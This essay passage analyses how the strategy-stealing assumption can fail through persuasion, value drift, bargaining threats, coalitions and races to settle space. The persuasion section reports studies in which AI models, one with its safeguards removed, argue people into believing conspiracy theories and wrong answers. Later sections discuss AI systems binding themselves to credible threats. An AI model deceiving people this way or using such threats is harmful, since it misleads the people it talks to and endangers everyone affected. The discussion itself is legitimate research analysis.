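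Persuading Paul may also be harder than these experiments suggest. The participants were paid volunteers who gave their opinions on public policy and had little to lose by changing their minds. Someone who controls a fortune has more reason to be suspicious, though a rival would also have more reason to keep trying to persuade them.

### True and false conclusions

If people could reliably recognise bad arguments, persuasion would favour whoever was right. Two recent sets of experiments tested this by having AI argue for true and false conclusions.

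Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for the theory or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first three studies, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 changed as follows:

| AI model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when AI argued against it |
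|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the AI was free to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. Telling it to make only accurate claims greatly weakened its arguments for the theories but made no clear difference to its arguments against them. So an agent that refuses to lie seems to lose little persuasive power if the facts support its conclusion. The accurate arguments for conspiracy theories still had some effect, because the AI could mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

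Truth had some advantages even when the AI could lie. In the first study, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. If a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This correction came immediately and addressed each false claim, which is more help than most people get.

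In a fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it, though no posts were published. Arguing against a theory reduced the proportion willing to share a post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points, whichever model was used. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false ideas from person to person.

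One of the four models in that study, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. So developers can create an asymmetry that doesn't come from human psychology.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with definite answers, mostly about physics and probability. An AI adviser argued for one of two answers. Across four experiments, it persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when its answer was right and 71% when it was wrong. The advantage of being right was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their own answer and almost nothing among those who were 50% confident.

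In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for AI advisers. AI may therefore weaken an advantage that truth has in ordinary conversation, although truth's smaller advantage with AI advisers could be due to chance.

People learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. If participants had seen the right answers to earlier questions, an AI that had always been right until then persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

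This is worrying for Paul, because nobody can show him the right answers to questions about what to value.

### Whether some values are easier to spread

Experiments on factual questions are only indirect evidence about values, because we can observe that the Earth is round but have no evidence of the same kind that beauty matters more than complexity.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for a stricter view and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for a more lenient one.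 Both changes were still there two weeks later.

The experiment can't show that strictness is easier to spread than leniency, because the chatbot argued for strictness only about acts that people had rated as fairly harmless, and for leniency only about acts they had rated as serious. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out as the explanation for the changes, but their sample was small.

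Familiar values may have an advantage. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) cites the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's theory that speakers persuade by appealing to values their audience already accepts. If he was right, concern for suffering should be easier to promote among humans than paperclips or complexity. But a skilled persuader could present an unfamiliar goal as serving a familiar one, for example by claiming that a more complex universe would be more beautiful.

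A direct test would take people with no strong view on either of two values and randomly assign each person one of them. The same AI would then argue for that value, with equal effort in both groups. Months later, the researchers would check how many people in each group still held the value and would give up money for it. Until somebody runs such a test, we can say that AI is very persuasive, but not that its persuasion favours a particular set of values.

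### The sixteenth-century noble

Values also change when nobody is trying to change them. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century noble who has very specific wishes for the distant future. It isn't clear that the noble can do anything to fulfil them. He can leave money and land to his children, but they will grow up in a different world and want different things.

His position is better if he wants less control. If his preferences are fairly crude, he can try to steer the culture or encourage people with a temperament like his to have more children. If he thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, he only has to wait and make sure civilisation does nothing rash in the meantime.

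This is value drift, a change in an agent's or a society's values that it would not have endorsed beforehand. Christiano considers it the most obvious and important way the strategy-stealing assumption has failed in the past. The noble's family might keep its share of the country's land for 500 years but use it for nothing he would have wanted.

Carlsmith points out that an agent that cares less about drift in its values can save the resources others spend on preventing it. Suppose two foundations start with equal funds and earn 5% a year. One spends 1% of its funds each year on checking that its staff still serve the founder's purpose. The other lets its staff do as they like. After a century, the careful foundation has only 28% of their combined wealth. Its founder may still have made the right choice, because the other foundation's money may no longer serve its founder's purpose and may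 instead go to whatever its staff have come to want.

Christiano worries about value drift between human generations roughly a tenth as much as about other kinds of value drift. Our own values exist because earlier generations gave way to later ones, and he thinks we should do the same for our successors. We could easily have been born in their place, but he finds it much less clear when we should feel this way about an AI. He also thinks that if we believe we are more right than our ancestors, we should be open to our descendants being more right than we are.

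This last argument is weaker than it looks. Any generation that judges the past by its own values will tend to think values have improved, however they have changed. A society that had come to admire cruelty would think its gentler ancestors were mistaken. The comparison is reassuring only if the changes came from something we would trust, such as better information or more careful argument.

Christiano's other reason is that drift between generations may soon become optional. He thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, and machines don't have to die and hand over to successors with different values. He is more concerned about the case where AI develops slowly, because genetic engineering, or new technology acting on culture, could then change what people want in unprecedented ways.

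### Values that spread through families

Some values spread because the people who hold them have many children and keep them in the group. The Amish, a North American Christian group that avoids much modern technology, are a well-documented example. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that their population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025. This is 3.4% a year, a rate that doubles the population every 21 years. Hardly anyone converts, so nearly all the growth comes from having large families and retaining the children, about 85% of whom join the church as adults.

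If the Amish population kept growing at its current rate and the rest of the American population stayed at about 340 million, the Amish would outnumber everyone else in about 200 years. Such growth may not last. The Hutterites, a related group who hold their property in common, had about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and roughly half as many by the 1990s.

The economist Robert Rowthorn modelled this kind of growth in *Religion, Fertility and Genes* (2011). He assumed that religious people have more children than secular people and that some of those children leave the religion. A simplified version shows why leaving matters so much. Suppose strict couples have three children on average and other couples have 1.8, and that everyone marries within their own group. The table shows what happens if nobody joins the strict group from outside:

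| Children who leave the strict group | Size of the strict group after one generation | Strict group's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135% | 75% |
| 20% | 120% | 50% |
| 30% | 105% | 25% |
| 40% | 90% | nearly 0% |

These long-run shares don't depend on how small the strict group is at the start. The strict group never takes over completely, because people who leave it keep adding to the rest of the population.

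Rowthorn also assumed that some people carry a gene that makes them more likely to become or remain religious. People who leave religion take the gene with them, so it spreads among secular people too. In his model, the gene eventually predominates even if many people leave, as long as religious people keep having more children than secular people and mostly marry each other. He didn't identify such a gene, so the result is hypothetical.

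Other groups can, to some extent, copy the growth without adopting the values. In Israel, even secular Jewish women have about two children each, well above the average in most rich countries. But governments have found it hard to increase family size by spending money. South Korea spent heavily on encouraging births for nearly two decades, and its fertility rate still fell to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023.

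A group's success in keeping its children may be even harder to copy. The Amish speak their own dialect and limit their use of technology, and their children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. These practices make it harder to leave, and stricter Amish groups tend to keep more of their children than more permissive ones. The strategy-stealing assumption fails for parents who want their children to choose freely among many ways of life, because they can't use these methods without giving up part of what they value.

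But they can attract other people's children, a strategy the Amish can't easily copy. In the row of the table where 20% leave, the rest of the population has too few children to replace itself, yet it keeps half the total because people join it. An open society can therefore hold its share against a strict group as long as enough of the group's children find the open society's way of life more appealing.

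The number of people who hold a value is only a rough guide to its influence. A group such as the Amish, which avoids higher education and most modern technology, will have less economic power than a typical group of the same size. If machines do most of the work, a larger population will have more influence only where each person has a vote or receives a share of what the machines produce. Unlike some possible rivals, the Amish also don't pursue growth for its own sake, so they could decide to have smaller families without giving up their faith.

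## Threats, gambles and coalitions in bargaining

A deal can waste nothing and still divide the gains very unevenly if one party would suffer far more without an agreement. Good agents are often that party. They care about people alive today and about the whole of the future, so a catastrophe may be worse for them than for a rival with narrower aims. The rival can then demand concessions in return for avoiding it.

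### What happens if talks fail

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining breaks down. Someone selling a house can hold out for a high price if she has another buyer, but has to accept less if she must move next week.

John Nash, whose argument about Hex gave the strategy-stealing assumption its name, analysed threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each party first declares what it will do if talks fail, and then says how much it wants. If there is enough to satisfy both demands, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats. Nash argued that rational parties will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If both value the prize in proportion to how much of it they get, party A receives

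(T + d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>) / 2

Here T is the total prize, and d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> are what A and B would get if talks failed. Only the difference between d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> matters, so a party can gain by threatening an action that would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt the other side more.

Suppose good agents and a rival are dividing 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each receives 50. Now suppose the rival can start a war that would cost it 10 and the good agents 50, because most of the dead would be people they care about. The rival's share rises to (100 − 10 + 50)/2 = 70, and the good agents get 30. Nobody fights, and no other division would be better for both sides.

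The good agents can copy the threat, but this doesn't help them. Each side's losses in the war would be the same whoever started it, so the disagreement point doesn't change and the good agents still get 30.

Nash's model assumes that both parties are bound to carry out their threats, because otherwise neither would want to once a threat had failed. People find it hard to bind themselves like this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, thinks such systems might be able to, for example by handing the negotiation to other AI systems whose instructions anyone can inspect.

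### A minority that threatens everything

Christiano gives the example of a minority with 1% of resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Nash's formula shows why it might ask for so much. Without the threat, each side would keep what it has if talks failed, so the formula gives the minority 1% and the majority 99%. With the threat, failed talks would leave both sides with nothing, and the majority would lose far more than the minority. The formula then gives each side 50%.

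According to the copying argument, the majority should split into 99 groups that each make the same threat. This would work if every group cared only about its own share, because all 100 groups would be in the same position and Nash's solution, extended to many parties, would give each 1%. But the groups in the majority share the same values. Any one of them that destroyed the world would also destroy the other 98 shares it cares about, so its threat is much harder to believe. Even if others believed it, a world with 100 doomsday devices would be far more likely to end by accident.

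The economist Thomas Schelling points out, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy those who comply. If the minority receives half and keeps its weapon, it can demand half of what remains. After five demands in all, the majority would have about 3%. If the majority expects this, it has little reason to agree to the first demand. The minority therefore has to show that it will stop, perhaps by giving up the weapon in exchange for its half.

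Schelling also warned that a side too capable of surprise attack may provoke the other to strike first. A majority with 99% of resources has a good chance of disarming a minority if it finds the weapon in time.

Leaders who try to seem reckless don't always convince their opponents. In October 1969, President Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, hoping that Soviet leaders would think he might do something dangerous and would put pressure on North Vietnam, but he didn't get the concessions he wanted. His threat was hard to believe because he obviously cared about his own country's survival. An AI system that didn't care about that might be more convincing.

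### A game in which the careful player surrenders

Wei Dai devised a small game in which the careful player loses even though nobody makes a threat. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. They value the possible results as follows:

| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would rather win, but likes B's victory much better than a disaster. B cares only about winning.

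A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

To solve the game, we start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will therefore press if it gets the chance. Knowing this, A compares its own options:

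- Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- Passing lets B press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
- Surrendering is worth 2.

A surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. The result is Pareto-efficient, because B already has the most it can get and any change that helped A would hurt B.

Two variations that are not in Dai's comment show where A's disadvantage comes from. If A were as indifferent to B's victory as B is to A's, surrendering and passing would both be worth nothing to A, so it would press and win 60% of the time. Caring about the difference between B's victory and a disaster reduces A's chance of winning from 60% to zero.

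A never wins when B moves first either, so turn order is not the cause. If B passed, A would pass too, because an even chance of each player winning is worth 2.5 to A. B would then expect 1.5. Pressing is worth 1.8 to B, so B presses at once. A then expects 1.2, compared with 2 when A moves first. Both players would prefer A to surrender before B presses.

The result does depend on how dangerous the button is. In Dai's original order of play:

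| Chance that pressing succeeds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Both pass, and each wins half the time |
| Between 50% and about 67% | A surrenders |
| Above about 67% | A presses at once |

If the button is too dangerous, B won't press it either. If it is fairly safe, even A thinks it is worth the risk. A surrenders only in the middle range, where the risk is acceptable to B but not to A.

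Whether A surrenders also depends on how much it values B's victory. With Dai's button, A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to it. That could be true of two governments or companies that would both use the future reasonably well. If B would turn everything into paperclips, A might value B's victory at close to zero and would press the button. The careful player is therefore most likely to give way to a rival it finds tolerable, so it loses less by doing so. In Dai's game, A gives up all of the influence but keeps two-thirds of the value it would have got from winning.

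### How close the contest is to unit-sum

Threats and surrenders of this kind can't arise in the unit-sum game that Taylor studied, where anything that hurts one side helps the other by the same amount. The review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* calls zero-sum contests "relatively harmless" for this reason, and says that games with a variable total are what lead people to bomb their neighbours. Dai offered his button game as a counterexample to strategy-stealing because its payoffs don't add up to a fixed total.

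Greenblatt replied to this game by saying that solving alignment would make the contest mostly unit-sum for people who care about long-run resources. If the 40% chance of disaster in Dai's game stands for the danger of building AI that nobody can control, solving alignment would remove most of that danger and make the button safe enough for A to press. Greenblatt also expects negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thinks few powerful actors will want to consume resources for the sake of it.

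He allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay. Empty space has settled into a low-energy state called the vacuum, but a state with even less energy may exist. If a small region fell into that state, it would form a bubble that expanded at almost the speed of light, too fast for anyone to see it coming, and destroyed everything it reached. If such a state exists, physicists expect a bubble to take vastly longer than the present age of the universe to form naturally, and nobody knows how to create one deliberately.

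A comment on Carlsmith's talk argues that strategy-stealing would have a problem if advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay, because agents with very few resources could then destroy everything unless somebody could stop them everywhere. Christiano's 1% minority could make its threat from any distant star system, as could a group a million times smaller.

Dai argues that easy negotiation doesn't solve the problem. Negotiation is already easy in his game, where the players reach an efficient result and nobody presses the button, yet the more careful player still loses. He argues that the possibility of a large war puts a more altruistic side at the same disadvantage, even if the war never happens, because that side cannot copy a threat of mutual destruction. He also thinks that racing to settle space could waste much of the prize, which Greenblatt doubts.

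Dai's last example concerns black holes. The entropy, or disorder, that a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so a civilisation that needs to get rid of entropy might get much more out of its resources by pooling them. The total at stake would then depend on whether the parties cooperated.

But this need not harm good values. If value grows with the square of resources, a majority with 99 units gets 9,801 on its own and a minority with 1 unit gets 1. Together they could get 10,000, which is 198 more than they get separately. Nash's solution divides this gain equally, so the majority ends up with 9,900 and the minority with 100, or 99% and 1% of the total. A variable total can therefore let one side exploit the other, but whether it does depends on how much each would lose if they failed to agree.

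Greenblatt's claim is therefore most plausible for agents who care only about long-run resources, in a world where nobody can easily destroy those resources. People who also want to protect everyone now alive are more vulnerable to threats, because a rival could threaten the current population even if it could not damage distant galaxies.

### Gambles that need no threat

A reckless party can gain an advantage just by taking risks that others refuse. Small groups have more reason to do this than large ones. Finnveden points out in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* that small groups have less incentive to help prevent extinction, though they benefit just as much when larger groups prevent it.

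Suppose a rival with 1% of resources can rush out an untested technology that has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, the rival takes one percentage point of the future from the majority. The rival's expected share rises from 1% to 1.96%, so it is willing to take the risk. The majority's expected share falls from 99% to 96.04%.

The majority does better to accept the loss than to copy the gamble. If it takes the same gamble to win back its percentage point, the chance of survival falls to about 96%, and its expected share is only 95.1%.

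The majority could instead give the rival two percentage points in exchange for not gambling, which would leave the rival with 3% and the majority with 97%. Both would be better off than if the rival had gambled, and nobody would take any risk. But the rival would have tripled its share because it was willing to risk everyone's lives, and other small groups would then have a reason to look for dangerous technologies. A ban would avoid this, if the majority could enforce it.

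Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for the suffering in the world might prefer an empty universe, and so might not regard extinction as a loss. Few people hold this view, and fewer still would try to bring such a universe about, but anyone who did would have an unusual advantage. Destroying things generally takes much less effort than building and protecting them, so a group that wanted an empty universe might get its way with resources that would achieve very little for anyone else. The majority cannot copy this strategy, because there is no equally easy way to fill a universe with flourishing lives.

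A bargain may still be possible. Suppose the group has a 10% chance of ending all life, and the majority offers to prevent the worst kinds of suffering, which would mean giving up 5% of what it hoped to achieve. The majority prefers this to a 10% chance of losing everything. The group should also accept if it values the certain reduction in suffering more than a 10% chance of an empty universe. As with the reckless rival, the majority gives up part of its own share to make the deal.

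Finnveden mentions a related case in which some groups want others to have less. Such a group gains from destroying resources even if it captures none of them, so the majority has to offer it more to prevent the destruction.

### Who can form a coalition

So far the sides in these contests have been fixed. If parties can choose whom to join, those that find it easiest to combine have an advantage. Suppose three parties each control a third of all military power, and any two can defeat the third. If two join forces first, they can take everything, even though all three started out equal.

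Agents whose goals can be written down may be better at this. Dai has suggested that AI systems could merge by combining their goals. If one wants paperclips and another wants staples, they could build a successor that values both, weighted by what each contributes, and give it all their resources. Each could inspect the successor before handing anything over. Afterwards they would have no reason to spend money guarding against each other.

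Good agents who are still deciding what they want have no finished goal to put into such a successor. They could still join by asking it to reserve a third of everything it wins for whatever they later choose, which is another use of flexible influence. But their partners might worry about what they will choose. An AI that wants paperclips can predict how an AI with a fixed goal will use its share of the winnings, but it cannot know whether humans will decide in 50 years that making paperclips is wrong.

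This advantage is still hypothetical, because nobody can reliably read the goals of today's AI systems from their inner workings. Good agents may also cooperate more easily with one another, since they share many values and can build trust over time.

Agents with fixed goals may also be quicker to commit themselves, which gives them an advantage over slower rivals. If one agent has irrevocably committed to taking 60% of a disputed resource, a rival that is still thinking can only accept 40% or fight. But committing early may be disastrous if both sides do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% before either can see that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

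### Refusing to give in

The simplest defence against threats is a policy of never giving in to them. If everyone knows about the policy and believes it, threats bring no reward, so a rival that responds to incentives won't make them.

The policy has to be in place before the rival commits itself. If the rival has already built a machine that will destroy the world unless it gets half, refusing comes too late. The policy also fails against a party that is not making a threat. In Dai's game, B presses the button because that is its best move, whatever A has said about threats. If A refuses to surrender, the best it can do is press the button itself, which gives it 1.8 instead of the 2 it would get by surrendering.

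Some writers on decision theory prefer a less absolute policy of accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If an equal division of 100 is fair and someone demands 60, we could accept 80% of the time. They would then expect 48, less than the 50 they could have had by asking for a fair share. The drawback is that both sides get nothing in the other 20% of cases.

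This policy works much less well against a large demand backed by a threat to end the world. If a minority is entitled to 1% and demands half, the majority would have to refuse more than 98% of the time to make the demand unprofitable. The policy is excellent if it deters everyone from making the threat, but if someone makes it anyway and means it, the majority will almost certainly refuse and the world will end.

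### Making failure less harmful

Other proposed defences would keep failed bargaining from causing a catastrophe. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to make future AI systems more likely to use such changes.

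In one version, the parties bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but agree that if talks fail they will simulate the war and accept the result. Suppose they have an 80% chance of agreeing to divide 100 into 70 for the rival and 30 for the good agents. If talks fail, a real war would destroy 60 and leave each side with 20. Before talks, the rival therefore expects 60 and the good agents expect 28. If they simulate the war instead, nothing is destroyed and each side gets 50 when talks fail, which raises the rival's expectation to 66 and the good agents' to 34.

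Both sides gain 6, so both have a reason to agree. But the rival still gets about twice as much as the good agents, because the simulation removed the waste but barely changed the difference in bargaining power.

A surrogate goal works in a similar way. Before bargaining begins, an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new than about the agent's original goal. For example, an AI that protects a city could also be made to care about a worthless statue. A rival then has reason to threaten the statue instead of the city. If the AI gives in, the rival gets as much as it would have by threatening the city, but if the AI refuses, only the statue is lost.

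A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes the AI cares about the statue and wants concessions more than it wants to harm the city. It therefore gives no protection against someone who wants an empty universe. It also doesn't protect against a reckless gamble, which would put the city at risk without anyone threatening it.

The Center stresses that these methods don't shift bargaining power or require the parties to agree on what is fair. This makes them easier for a rival to accept, but it also means they cannot restore the share that good agents lose by caring more about disaster.

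Even a change that would benefit everyone may be hard to adopt. If failure becomes less harmful, a party may demand more, as an insured driver may take less care. The Center suggests that parties could insist on "participation independence", meaning that each makes the same demands as it would have made if the other had refused to take part. They would need to check this, which is difficult because it depends on what a party would have done in a situation that never occurred. The parties might also prefer different changes and have to bargain over which one to use.

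Hasty rules could also remove these options. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), a summary of work by DiGiovanni and colleagues, describes how agents that can read one another's programs could limit the damage without prior coordination. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each has its own reason to choose a strategy that prevents the worst failures. According to the Center, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the others' demands. For instance, if two parties each demand 60 out of 100, each is sure to get at least 40.

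This would be much better than mutual destruction, but the guarantee depends on what the rival demands. The majority is sure of 50 if Christiano's minority demands half, but only 10 if it demands 90.

### Changing what each side would lose

Good agents who want to keep their share have to change the disagreement point. They can start by estimating what each side would lose if talks failed, and whether the rival could and would make the talks fail. A rival that would lose as much as they would has no bargaining advantage over them.

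In the example of the war in which the rival would lose 10 and the good agents 50, the rival received 70. If the good agents build shelters that reduce their own losses to 20, the rival's share falls to 55 and the good agents' share rises from 30 to 45. They could therefore justify spending up to 15 on the shelters, even if the war never came. If they can also raise the rival's losses to 40, for example by threatening to destroy its factories, their share rises to 60.

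The rival can respond by protecting its factories or finding new targets, so both sides may spend heavily. Good agents may also refuse some kinds of retaliation. But shelters and distant settlements protect people from accidents and natural disasters as well as from threats, so good agents have reasons to build them anyway. No shelter would help against vacuum decay, and the only protection would be to make sure nobody within reach could set it off.

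## Rivals that value growth for its own sake, and the settlement of space

A paperclip-maximiser wants resources to make something, so it dislikes waste as much as good agents do. A rival that values growth for its own sake may not mind waste, and might treat a galaxy mainly as fuel for reaching the next one. Such a rival matters most in the settlement of space, because almost all resources lie beyond Earth and nobody owns them yet.

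### A race that everyone would rather slow down

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how civilisations would spread if nobody could enforce property rights in unsettled places. A "seed", a spacecraft that can found a colony, lands at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows for a while, then turns its resources into new seeds and launches them. The first seed to reach an oasis gets it. Hanson assumed that colonists want different things, or come to, and that each colony decides for itself how to expand.

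If this goes on for long enough, the colonists at the front will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives the journey. It has ten successors, more than it needs to continue its line. Another colony could use the same resources for 100 faster seeds with the same chance of survival, and its single successor would get ahead of the first colony's ten. The pressure to go faster disappears only when each colony at the front puts all its resources into seeds and, on average, just one of them survives.

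The colonists might all prefer a slower race that left more to enjoy. Carlsmith uses Hanson's scenario as a standard example of a negative-sum dynamic. But an agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce once the seeds had left. When Wei Dai suggested in March 1998 that other colonists in the same area could act as enforcers, Hanson replied that the effort needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The colonists would therefore need to agree on the rules before launching. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) likewise argues that the kinds of colonist who end up on the frontier depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

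Without such rules, the race could change who stays in it. Colonists who would rather stop and enjoy what they have will fall behind, so those at the front will increasingly be the ones who want to be there, whatever they have to give up. Even if everyone regretted the waste at first, the remaining rivals could eventually be colonists who don't.

### A rival with no reason to stop

Carlsmith calls values of this kind "locust-like". Carl Shulman used the name earlier on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), where "Locusts" compete for the universe with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill it with people leading happy lives. In Carlsmith's example, locusts arrive in a galaxy and burn it as fast as they can to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maximiser would gladly agree with good agents not to do this, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn the galaxy.

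Dai has proposed a small model of the race. Two players, A and B, each own half of galaxy 1 and compete for galaxy 2. A burns an amount c<sub>A</sub> of its half and B burns c<sub>B</sub>. Each wins a share of galaxy 2 in proportion to what it burned, so A ends up with

(0.5 − c<sub>A</sub>) + c<sub>A</sub>/(c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>)

If both players want as much as possible in total, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy. They split galaxy 2 equally and end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it without burning anything, each would have had one full galaxy. The race wastes a quarter of the total resources, but neither player gains an advantage over the other.

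Dai's model has no locusts, but we can add one by changing what B wants. If B cares only about its share of galaxy 2, it burns its whole half of galaxy 1. A's best reply is to burn 0.207 of galaxy 1, which wins it 29% of galaxy 2 and leaves it with 0.586 galaxies in total. If A burned more, it would give up more of galaxy 1 than it gained in galaxy 2.

A deal can still help. If both sides accept the 29–71 split without burning anything, A ends up with 0.793. B gets the same 71% as before, so a slightly larger share would give it a reason to agree. Even so, A gets less than a third of the new galaxy, although the two sides started out equal. If B values the burning itself, even this deal is impossible, because B would be giving up something it wants.

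The locust's advantage depends on how much there is to win. The next table keeps A's and B's starting resources the same but changes the size of the new territory:

| New territory, in galaxies | A's best amount to burn | A's share of the new territory | A ends with | A would have with an equal split and no burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 29% | 0.586 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
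| 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 50 | 50.5 |

If the new territory is at least twice the size of the old, A does best to burn everything it has, as the locust does, and wins half the new territory. The strategy-stealing assumption then holds, and when the prize is 100 galaxies, the race uses up only 1% of what A could have had. The locust gains an advantage when the new territory is worth little more than the old, because A then has a reason to stop and the locust doesn't.

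Shulman reached a similar conclusion without a model. He argued that the Eudaimonians could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for welfare. Their probes would need extra instructions about what to do once they arrived, but these would be tiny compared with the data a probe needs for navigation and building. He guessed that carrying them might slow a probe by a trillionth, which would put it a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years.

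Shulman's argument requires the reachable universe to be finite. If there were always more to claim, even a speed advantage of one trillionth would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones. But there is a limit to what anyone can claim, because distant galaxies are receding too fast to reach. One commenter agreed with Shulman but added that good agents would have to control much of the frontier from the start, and would need great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

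### What extra speed costs

Carlsmith's example assumes that burning a galaxy makes a useful difference to speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, and energy becomes less and less useful as a probe approaches that limit. The kinetic energy of a probe with mass *m* and speed *v* is

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) × mc²

where *c* is the speed of light and mc² is the probe's rest energy, the energy that converting all its mass would release. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, this gives:

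| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of rest energy | Time behind a light beam after a billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10 million years |
| 0.999 | 21 | 1 million years |
| 0.9999 | 70 | 100,000 years |

Travelling at 0.999 of the speed of light instead of 0.99 takes three and a half times as much energy, and it shortens a journey of a billion light years by about 9 million years, or less than 1%.

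Slowing down at the other end makes speed more expensive. A probe that brakes with its own rocket has to carry fuel, and even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would have to start the journey with 14 times the mass of its payload at 0.99 of light speed and 45 times at 0.999. Including this fuel, the last step takes about eleven times as much energy. (On the longest journeys, the expansion of the universe does much of the braking for free.)

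These multiples are less demanding than they sound, because probes are tiny compared with stars. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that a civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system's resources to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, where they would build more probes to settle the stars. Their plan showed that this was physically possible, but they didn't design it to win a race.

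In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) asked what difference a race to settle space would make. He assumed that advanced civilisations can convert matter into energy perfectly. By his figures, the mass of one solar system could then send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. Higher speeds would require more matter, but a civilisation could gather it from a region very small compared with the space it would settle.

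Other obstacles would limit a probe's speed before energy ran out, and at that limit, burning another galaxy wouldn't make it any faster. At these speeds, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculated that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 99.995% before getting that hot. A single grain of dust can also destroy a small probe.

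Sandberg concluded that settling space on a large scale need not waste significant resources. If he is right, Carlsmith's locusts would gain little from burning galaxies to expand faster, and good agents could keep up with them without using up much.

### More ships instead of faster ones

Greenblatt reasoned similarly in his exchange with Dai. He thought a civilisation could use a very small fraction of its resources to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so using more wouldn't help. He added that he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be completely wrong. Dai first pointed out that each increase in speed takes more energy than the last, but accepted that this didn't settle the matter. He then argued that a side could use its extra resources to build more colony ships, and warships to escort them.

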